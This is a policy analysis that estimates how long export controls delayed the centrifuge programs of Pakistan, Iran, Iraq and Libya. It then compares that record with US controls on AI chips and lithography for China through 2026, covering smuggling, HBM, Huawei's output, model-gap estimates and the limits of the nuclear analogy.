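| 1997, Iran enlarges the effort | None; about 1 year faster | 8 years |

The right-hand column overstates the delay because it includes the time taken to build the plant, while Kemp's average ends when a design is ready for mass production. A better baseline for the whole job might be Union Carbide's 1964 forecast of about nine years for a country with little industry that had American knowledge and foreign advisers. Iran took 20 years from the drawings to production, which is 11 years over that forecast, compared with 18 over Kemp's average. The middle column understates the delay because it stops when a machine has run once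 on xenon, before the design is ready for mass production. Iran probably reached Kemp's milestone in about 2001 or 2002, when it committed itself to a large plant and, by its own account, was learning to make the last of the components. That would put it 12 or 13 years over the average.

Each of these figures includes delay that controls did not cause. The nine years to the first test include about six in which Iran had only three researchers on the project. The 18 years also include the suspension of 2003 to 2005, which held up the first large cascades by roughly two years. Removing both periods from the 18 years leaves about ten, which include delays from a difficult design, bad parts from Khan, inexperienced workshops and poor management as well as any refusals. The subtraction measures only how much slower Iran was than a group of mostly richer countries.

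The estimated delay for Pakistan also depends on the milestone chosen. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, about four years longer than the unaided programs. But Pakistan had working centrifuges about two years after Khan took over, so by that milestone it was not delayed.

Kemp and Montgomery blame the four years mainly on Khan's design. Before Pakistan adopted it, the country's engineers had been planning a simpler centrifuge with a single short rotor. Dropping that plan meant they also had to change all their other plans for enrichment, which took more time. If this account is right, most of the gap between Pakistan and the average would have existed even without any refusals.

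### Seven years and seventeen

In the broadest comparison, which includes every route to a bomb, Hymans looked at 17 projects that governments had launched with a clear decision to get nuclear weapons. He counted the years from that decision to the first successful test or, in a few cases, to the first usable but untested weapons.

Seven of the projects began before 1970, and all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten began later. When Hymans published his book in 2012, only three of those ten had succeeded (Pakistan's, South Africa's and North Korea's), after about 17 years on average. Six had ended without a bomb, including Libya's, which lasted 33 years. He left the outcome of the tenth, Iran's, open.

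These results contradicted most experts, who expected the bomb to become easier to build as knowledge spread. Hymans quotes two veterans of the American nuclear program who thought a well-industrialised society could build one in under three years.

The ten-year gap between the averages is an uncertain estimate of delay, because the later average of 17 years comes from only three projects. Hymans counts 5 years for South Africa, 18 for Pakistan and 29 for North Korea, so South Africa was faster than the average early project. Without North Korea, the later average falls to 11.5 years. The dates are also disputable. Hymans ends North Korea's project in 2009 because he regards its 2006 test as a failure. Lisa Langdon Koch, in the 2014 political science dissertation *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, dates Pakistan's ability to deliver a weapon by aircraft to 1986, four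 years before Hymans counts its project as successful.

Hymans calls the data "hardly unimpeachable", but he finds the same trends in other lists of projects. The fall in the success rate is the better supported result. If success were unrelated to starting date, the chance that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes would be about 1 percent.

Hymans attributes the slowdown to mismanagement. In his view, scientists build weapons quickly when they have ample resources, control their own work and feel committed to the project. Governments with strong legal institutions tend to leave them alone, while rulers who face few such constraints tend to interfere, reward loyalty over skill and drive good people away. Most early projects belonged to states with strong legal institutions, and most later ones to states without them. China looks like an exception, since it tested a bomb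 after nine years under Mao. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected his experts from political interference.

Tighter controls are a rival explanation for why projects became slower. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that the speed of proliferation depends on how much suppliers compete. When suppliers form a cartel, fewer countries can get what they need. The timing fits her argument, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in 1975, early in the slowdown.

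Hymans answers that inspections and export bans were feeble until the early 1990s, and that the slowdown began well before then. Western governments had not noticed the scale of Iraq's program. This is a good argument against giving the formal rules much credit, but a weaker one against crediting individual refusals. France and Switzerland stopped important shipments to Pakistan around 1980, and Iran went to the black market in the 1980s after several governments turned it down.

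Hymans's critics think he dismissed rival explanations too quickly. In a roundtable by McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann objects that the main case studies in Hymans's book give little evidence of how much management matters compared with other causes. Hymans had claimed that management explains at least as much as export controls and safeguards do. Fuhrmann thinks this may be true but does not follow from the evidence.

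Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, questioned Hymans's account of Iraq. He pointed out that Saddam Hussein largely left his nuclear scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, yet they achieved little. Kampani blamed a shortage of skilled people, weak industry and the project's scientific chief. He also asked why the same regime succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons. Hymans agreed that researchers should try to measure the causes against each other, but replied that scholars had not yet worked out the rival explanations well enough to test them.

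The averages can't show how much of the delay came from stricter suppliers and how much from the kind of state seeking the bomb, because both changed at about the same time. The two causes also reinforce each other, since a badly run program takes longer to replace a missing part. Comparisons within one country, such as between Iraq's electromagnetic and centrifuge programs, are more useful.

### Other reasons for lost time

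Leaders sometimes slow a program on purpose. Koch distinguishes a program's stage, which outsiders can often see eventually, from decisions about its pace, which leaders usually make in secret. By her account, Pakistan decided to speed up in 1975 and again in 1977, and to slow down in 1989. By then its leaders thought they could deter an attack, and the United States was pressing them to stop. An analyst who saw only the slowdown could easily have attributed it to export controls.

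Iran also paused parts of its nuclear work. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had halted its weapons program in 2003. If so, forecasts of an Iranian bomb by 2005 or 2011 were probably wrong for reasons that had little to do with centrifuge parts. A suspension of enrichment that also began in 2003 delayed the pilot cascade by about 28 months. This delay has the clearest dates of any in these programs.

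War can end a program, as in Iraq in 1991, or prompt one, as Israel's attack on the Iraqi reactor did ten years earlier.

The effects of sabotage are particularly hard to separate from those of export controls. When Israeli and American officials moved their estimated dates back in January 2011, they relied mainly on reports that Iran was having trouble with its centrifuges. A computer virus had attacked the equipment that ran the machines, but bad parts could have caused similar trouble. Sabotage also adds to the effect of controls, because replacing destroyed centrifuges uses up spare bellows and makes a shortage of steel more serious. Montgomery adds that what governments learned about the designs Khan sold helped the saboteurs. Adding separate estimates for sabotage and controls would therefore count some months of delay twice.

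The people who make estimates often have a stake in them. The Los Angeles Times explains the early Israeli dates as attempts to draw attention to a danger that Israel thought others were ignoring. In 2011 American officials wanted Iran to believe that a bomb was still years away, because its leaders might then accept limits instead of enduring sanctions a little longer. Williamson was judging a campaign that his own agency had largely run. Hymans blames exaggerated estimates for the invasion of Iraq and wants to prevent another such war. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but an estimate deserves more trust when it goes against the interests of the person making it, as Israel's later date in 2011 at least partly did.

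Panels of experts avoid some of these biases but have no better data. The Wisconsin Project's panel concluded that export controls had slowed Iran's program but did not say by how many years. It added that "determining the specific impact of export controls requires some speculation".

### States that gave up

Writers often conclude that controls work except against a determined state. The Wisconsin Project's panel found that controls "cannot prevent a determined country from developing nuclear weapons". Millwee considers American nonproliferation policy largely effective except where a state is "truly committed" to building a bomb.

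Claims about how long export controls delay a determined state are hard to test because people usually call a state determined after seeing it persist. If Iran had given up in 1993, after three researchers had worked for six years without producing a reliable centrifuge, historians would probably call its program half-hearted, and nobody would ask how long the controls had delayed it.

Hymans counts only dedicated projects and leaves out states that merely explored the idea of a bomb. Montgomery puts Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the explorers and thinks that a lack of motivation held them back. That is plausible for rich countries that could have made their own parts. In a poorer country, the motivation may have faded partly because foreign parts were hard to get. If controls led such a state to stop, they would have worked better than any in the record, yet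 the state would be missing from the sample. Estimates based on Pakistan and Iran therefore probably understate the effect of controls on the average state that considers enriching uranium.

Pakistan and Iran are the right cases for estimating how long controls delay a state that is set on enrichment, provided we can recognise such a state in advance. Money, staff and orders from the top are better signs of determination than eventual success. By those signs, Pakistan was determined from the mid-1970s, but Iran only from about 1997. Determination can also change. The Wisconsin Project's panel takes Iran's 2003 order to halt its weapons program as evidence that outside events can influence its leaders.

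### Delays that shrink later

A control can slow a state at one stage and help it at the next. Daniel Salisbury's chapter in *Atomic Backfires*, edited by Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics, covers the unintended consequences of restricting supply. According to Herzog's summary of the chapter in the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?*, controls can encourage a state to make parts at home, get better at illicit buying and form closer ties with less scrupulous suppliers.

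Any of these could make the delay depend on when one measures it. If suppliers tighten their controls ten years after a state has learned to make a part, the state may by then be further ahead than if it had kept importing, so the delay at that date could be zero or negative. Herzog gives no figures for how often this happens. Iran's experience with carbon fibre may fit this pattern, but only if Iran learned to make the fibre itself.

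### Estimates for each case

The estimates in the table cover only the delay that controls caused. "Medium" confidence means dated events set a reasonably firm limit on the delay. "Low" means the figure rests on one person's judgement or a rough comparison. None deserves high confidence, because no dated record shows a program waiting only for a missing part.

For states that kept pursuing enrichment, the delays that have been given a figure or a firm limit are no more than about two years. But these episodes are the easiest to date. The longest delay was in Iran's early years, and nobody can work out how much of it was due to controls.

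| Case | Chokepoint | Estimated delay from controls | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, from 1978 | Inverters | Short | Pakistan soon copied them | Medium |
| Pakistan, 1979–81 | Bellows and rotors | Up to 2 years | Williamson's estimate, probably against Pakistan's own schedule | Low |
| Iran, 1987–98 | P-1 parts from established makers | Unknown part of about 9 years | Comparison with unaided programs | Very low |
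| Iran, 2009–11 | Maraging steel | Less than 2 years in expanding its IR-1 plants | Length of the pause in growth | Medium |
| Iran, 2011–13 | Carbon fibre, perhaps magnets | Up to about 15 months by August 2013 | Comparison with the pace of the IR-1 | Low |
| Iraq, 1990–91 | Machine tools | Up to 5 months before bombing ended the program | Dates of the embargo and the war | Medium |
| Libya, 2002–03 | Rotors | About a year when the program ended, perhaps permanent | Rotors still missing a year after other large deliveries began | Low |
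| North Korea, from about 1998 | Unclear | No estimate possible | No reliable dates | None |

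## China's AI chips under export controls

Since 2019 the United States and its allies have kept the most advanced chipmaking machines from China, and since October 2022 the United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips. This case is still unfolding, unlike most of the centrifuge cases. The latest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so most accounts of its effects are forecasts.

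AI chips are processors that do many simple calculations at once, which is what training and running an AI model requires. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones, and TSMC of Taiwan makes them. In China, Huawei designs the leading AI chips, called Ascend, and SMIC is its main manufacturer. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM.

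Chip factories print circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, called immersion machines, focus the light through water and can print fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times.

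Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. They divide a chip's peak speed by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The count ignores software and the links between chips, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese hardware.

### The controls from 2019 to 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
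| 2019 | The Netherlands, under American pressure, blocks the sale of an EUV machine to China |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | It extends the rules to more chips, more countries and Chinese-owned firms abroad |
| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory |
| 2025 | It drops a plan for worldwide chip licensing, and stops and then resumes sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20 |
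| January 2026 | It agrees to consider sales of a stronger chip, the H200 |
| November 2026 | It restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies by data centres abroad |

The October 2022 rules set performance limits on chips, and Nvidia soon designed two, the A800 and H800, that fell just inside them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that thought the limits far too loose, reports in *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* that Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of these chips and billions of dollars' worth of chipmaking tools. The October 2023 revision tightened the limits to cover both chips. It also put 13 Chinese chip developers and subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

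The US government was slow to close other gaps. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), chips well suited to running models kept reaching China until 2025 because officials took months to act on warnings.

In January 2026 the United States loosened its rules on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse any application, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it would judge each case separately. A seller had to show that American customers would face no delay, that an independent laboratory had tested the chips, and that China would receive no more than half as many as American buyers had. Few chips seem to have reached China this way. Kok, Yew and Ng report in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (2026)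 that Nvidia stopped shipping H200s despite holding some licences, and that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong.

The United States tightened the rules again in 2026. In May it confirmed that Chinese-owned firms need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, a requirement that had become unclear, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A November rule covers rented computing power. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American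 buyers. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Congress is considering further bills, including one that would block the DUV machines China can still import.

### Lithography

China has a large stock of foreign lithography machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) cites imports of about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Chinese factories can still buy one of ASML's immersion models under Dutch controls. China uses such machines to make chips of the 7-nanometre generation. TSMC started making that generation in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips, which fit far more transistors into the same area.

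China moved from prototypes to production of its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, though only for limited commercial use, according to Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. At that rate, China would need 36 years to make as many DUV machines as it imported in those four years.

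China has built a prototype EUV machine, but it is far from ready for factory use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed the prototype early that year. It produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. James found in August 2026 that the prototype had still produced no chips.

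In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more, and a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints its chips. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the device is three to five years from mass production. The light source is only one part of a machine with more than 100,000 components.

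Forecasts differ largely because they refer to different milestones. Forecasts by Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, appear in Low and colleagues' article. Somala and Bye (2026) made theirs for Epoch AI, a research group, in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

| Source | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
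| Patel | Fully Chinese DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| Somala and Bye | Chinese machines able to make the densest chips | Probably after 2030 |
| Low and colleagues | Chinese DUV machines making 7-nanometre chips on a large scale | Mid-2030s |
| Low and colleagues | Chinese EUV machines in large-scale commercial use | Late 2030s |

Both Patel and Low et al. could be right about EUV. ASML shipped its first EUV machine in 2006, and commercial chip production with EUV began 13 years later, in 2019. If the Shenzhen prototype is about where ASML was in 2006, the same pace would bring China to commercial production in 2038.

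Low and colleagues similarly derive their dates from ASML's history. They note that China could move faster than ASML did because it can learn from ASML's path and has extensive state support. But ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and China may have to build substitutes for many of them. Because the forecast for EUV is based on only one company's history, it could easily be wrong by several years. The late 2030s still seem a better guess than 2028, because making a few working chips is much easier than running a factory.

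### High-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies bought a lot of foreign memory before the December 2024 ban. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, estimates that each Huawei Ascend 910C chip uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would supply about 1.6 million chips. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 alone. Unless its newer chips need much less memory, Huawei must by now depend heavily on smuggled or Chinese-made stacks.

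The main Chinese memory maker is CXMT. Futurum puts it one generation behind, because in 2026 it is shipping the equivalent of memory that SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024. CXMT plans to make the next generation in 2027. Futurum expects a downturn in the memory market in 2028 to give China a chance to catch up.

China may find it harder to make enough AI chips than to make good ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* names memory and factory capacity as the main bottlenecks, and cites analysts who think 20,000 wafers a month could be enough for several million AI chips a year. SMIC's advanced lines could handle about 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and should reach 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

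On those figures, Huawei could be making far more than 1.5 million chips. A memory shortage is one likely reason it isn't. SMIC may also be discarding more faulty chips than analysts assumed, or using its lines for phone processors. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity, so it can make little more of anything until new lines open.

### Finished chips

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and about one-seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Nvidia will make 6 million chips, and Huawei will make a quarter as many. From these figures, Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

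The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips will widen. It compares the two companies' published plans and finds that the best American chip, about five times as powerful as Huawei's best when the article appeared, would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei announced a faster schedule in September 2026, so that figure may now be too high. Nvidia has also been improving its chips quickly, and whether the gap grows or stays stable depends on Huawei keeping to its schedule.

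To make up for its factories' limits, Huawei plans larger chips, designs that calculate at lower precision, and systems that link 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's fastest connections join 72. In systems that large, distant chips exchange data more slowly. Huawei also intends to stack layers of circuits from 2030, but Nvidia reportedly plans to do so in 2028.

Software for Chinese chips is also a weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. They can train models without Western chips, though with drawbacks. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

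The largest data centres show a similar gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye expect Huawei's site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

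### China's share of the world's computing power

Chinese companies have never had to rely on Chinese chips alone. Nvidia still had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. Smugglers also brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of all the computing power in China, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

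*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a larger figure. It was written for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on chip shipments, and says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. In January 2026, the world's AI chips provided about 15 million H100-equivalents and drew about 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be more than 2 million H100-equivalents. That is above the top of Epoch AI's range, though the SemiAnalysis figure may include most of 2026.

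Some of the evidence from Nanos and colleagues is public. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan counts them by where it ships them. Ordinary servers explain some of the difference. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of about $350,000 to $450,000, and Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers would cost that much.

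If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, the country had about 2 million at the end of 2025, or roughly 13 percent of the world's 15 million. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that is close to this, with 15 percent for China and 70 percent for the United States. Five American companies together own more than 70 percent of the world total (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*).

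Countries' shares of computing power don't include what Chinese companies rent abroad. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues estimates that this rented power is about 30 percent of what those companies have available. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the rented total to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, but most of that growth is now in doubt.

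### The gap between the best models

The best Chinese AI models are much closer to the best American ones than Chinese chips are to American chips. Most estimates of the gap between models compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a fair substitute for comparing the countries because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, although China has closed models too.

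| Source | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | About 2 to 3.5 months, down from nearly 10 in December 2024 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| The same study, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows differ because developers can train a model, on purpose or by accident, on the questions in a public test. The private tests are probably the better measure of ability, and the gap is about twice as large on them.

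The sources also disagree about the trend. One puts the widest gap in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, and another puts the narrowest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. R1 was much better at reasoning, so the gap may have narrowed sharply within weeks, but the two sources still differ on what has happened since. None of the sources shows the gap clearly widening to match the growing difference in computing power.

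RAND's explanation is that a laboratory can gather enough chips for one large training run even if the country as a whole is short of them. The shortage does more to limit how many models a country can train, how many experiments its researchers can run, and how many customers it can serve. Chinese laboratories have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, so some of their progress depends on computing that American companies paid for.

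Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months, now that Washington and American laboratories are acting against smuggling, renting and distillation at once. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports that CNBC has also suggested the gap could widen through 2027. Both predictions came within weeks of the new rule.

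### Whether the controls slowed China or sped up its industry

Supporters of the controls rely mostly on the figures for chips. RAND concludes that the controls have substantially slowed China's progress in AI and semiconductors by raising its costs. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei is falling further behind because it can't get around them. Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese laboratories, wants tighter controls and says loosening them could bring China close to the frontier by 2028.

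Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Chinese executives, who have little reason to exaggerate their difficulties to investors. Kok and colleagues quote Martin Lau, president of the technology company Tencent, who said of the November rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data centre plans. DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

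Critics reply that the controls have given China a reason to replace American technology. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Strategy* argues that Washington is overreaching in defence while Chinese companies develop cheaper and more efficient AI. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) think the new rule reduces access to chips in the short term but gives Beijing more reason to develop its own. Investors seem to agree. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports that shares in Chinese chip suppliers rose sharply after the rule.

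The critics can also point to real growth. Nvidia had 55 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, and Chinese companies supplied much of the rest. SMIC's advanced capacity is on course to grow by almost 80 percent in two years, and CXMT is only a generation behind in memory. James adds that Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools now outsell KLA, an American toolmaker. But KLA specialises in inspection equipment, so outselling it doesn't mean they have caught up with the leaders in etching.

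It is hard to tell how much of this growth the controls caused. Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance before 2022, and booming demand for AI would have helped Chinese chipmakers anyway. But the controls very probably increased demand for Chinese chips by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and a guaranteed market is valuable to a new industry. The controls also limited the number and quality of chips Huawei could make by keeping EUV machines from its suppliers.

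China may also be short of computing power because it spends less. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's investment in AI infrastructure at 15 to 20 percent of America's, even after an expected doubling in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). By Epoch AI's earlier estimate, China had about 21 percent of America's computing power, which is roughly what one would expect from the difference in spending.

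The controls may still be partly responsible, because companies that can't buy chips have less reason to build data centres for them. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, both the controls and a shortage of capital are to blame, and start-ups suffer most. Nobody has shown how much more Chinese companies would have spent if they could have bought whatever chips they wanted.

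China's government has turned away nearly as much computing power as Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, will produce in 2026, apparently to protect the market for Chinese chips. The 600,000 H200s it kept in Hong Kong have about the same peak speed as 600,000 H100s, while Huawei's output for the year will equal at most about 750,000 H100s, assuming every chip is as fast as the Ascend 950. American controls did not directly cause this loss, but the risk that Washington will cut off supplies again gives Beijing a good reason to accept it.

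On present evidence, the controls have left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have had. The claim that they backfired is a prediction about the 2030s. It would come true if China built a complete chip industry years earlier than it would have under free trade and had more or cheaper chips as a result. Judging by forecasts for lithography, that is unlikely before the mid-2030s.

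The controls have also never been tight for long. Smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power in China at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies now rent almost as large a share of their total computing power abroad. The small gap between models up to 2026 therefore shows how well Chinese laboratories did under controls with large holes. If the November rule closes most of those holes, models trained in 2027 will be the first good test of what the laboratories can do under tight controls.

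## How far the centrifuge record applies to AI chips

For states that kept trying to enrich uranium, the delays that can be bounded were about two years or less. That figure does not carry over directly to AI chips, although many writers compare the two technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controlling chips much as suppliers have tried to control nuclear materials and equipment.

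### Who draws the comparison

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) compare training an AI model to enriching uranium, though they acknowledge that the match is loose. Both are long, expensive processes that depend on an input that is hard to make and that governments could monitor. But a chip does the work without being used up, so it is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

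Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium" and cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent. They credit export controls with helping make catastrophes with weapons of mass destruction rare. The centrifuge cases support this claim only modestly, since the controls slowed Pakistan and Iran but did not stop them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees the American chip rules of October 2022 as the start of "a de facto non-proliferation regime".

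Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looks at inspections instead of supply controls. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, but an earlier system, designed around the sites that states declared, repeatedly missed secret sites. Baker thinks states could check an agreement on large-scale AI training with no more difficulty than they have managed in the nuclear case, provided they first find ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited system that they could expand later.

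Critics say AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, calls the dominance of today's chip suppliers temporary and says controls give a country only "a window of time" before its competitors catch up. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI lacks the sharp line between civil and military programs that exists in nuclear technology. That line lets suppliers sell nuclear equipment on condition that inspectors check its use, but no inspector checks how a Chinese data centre uses its chips.

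Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because understanding why a nuclear policy would not suit AI is also instructive. Several of the differences affect how long a control lasts, with some lengthening that time and others shortening it.

### A fixed quantity and a moving frontier

A centrifuge program needs a fixed amount of enriched uranium. Once a state has enough for a few bombs, the delay is over, however old its machines are. The uranium also stays usable, so whatever Iran can recover of its 60 percent enriched stock is as useful for a weapon now as it was before the strikes.

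A company trying to match the best AI models never reaches such a stopping point, because it has to keep buying more and better chips, and its stockpile loses value as competitors get newer ones. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites experts who think a single leading model could need millions by 2030. A control can therefore keep working after the target has learned to make the chip it was first refused.

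Cheaper training does not close this gap by itself. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better chips and methods. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, the cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the largest spenders can also do more with their money, so they stay ahead. They lose their advantage only where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for instance, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement is hardly worth paying for.

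Some AI capabilities may have a threshold like the bomb's. A government that fears a model able to help design a biological weapon cares when a hostile group can first get one, and it matters little whether a better model exists elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues suggest that for such a fixed capability, controls on computing power may decide "not whether but *when*" it becomes available. The centrifuge record supports the same conclusion.

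### Older chips, better methods and copied models

States could avoid the controls on centrifuges by building many simple machines instead of fewer good ones. Sastry and colleagues expect a country without the best chips to use larger numbers of lower-grade ones, and Huawei is already doing this.

Older chips are a poorer substitute for advanced chips than simple centrifuges were for advanced centrifuges. Centrifuges in a cascade only pass gas to one another, but chips training a model have to exchange data constantly, so doubling the number of slow chips usually less than doubles the useful work they do. A state could also build a simple centrifuge without any part that suppliers controlled, while China still makes even its older chips largely with imported lithography machines. The first disadvantage may shrink with research on distributed training, which divides one training run among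 separate groups of chips. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that both leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing such research.

More efficient training has no real counterpart in enrichment. Iran could build better centrifuges, but it could not cut the amount of separative work it needed by two-thirds every year. AI researchers have been cutting the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability at roughly that rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

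Chip controls are unlikely to stop a country from finding better AI methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits on computing power would dramatically slow their discovery.

The comparison is weakest for trained models. Pakistan still needed years of work after Khan stole the centrifuge drawings, but someone who copies a trained model has its abilities at once. According to Barnett, a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the largest publicly downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Stealing or publishing a model can therefore end a delay however well governments control chips, although serving millions of users would still take a great many chips.

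### Fewer suppliers and a much larger buyer

Chip controls have the advantage that fewer companies make the goods they cover. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, compared with one for EUV machines and three for nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Pakistan took only a few years to replace the bellows that France withheld. China was refused EUV machines in 2019 and has had no other source since. If it starts using its own on a large scale only in the late 2030s, as Low and colleagues forecast, the refusal will have been useful for nearly twenty years.

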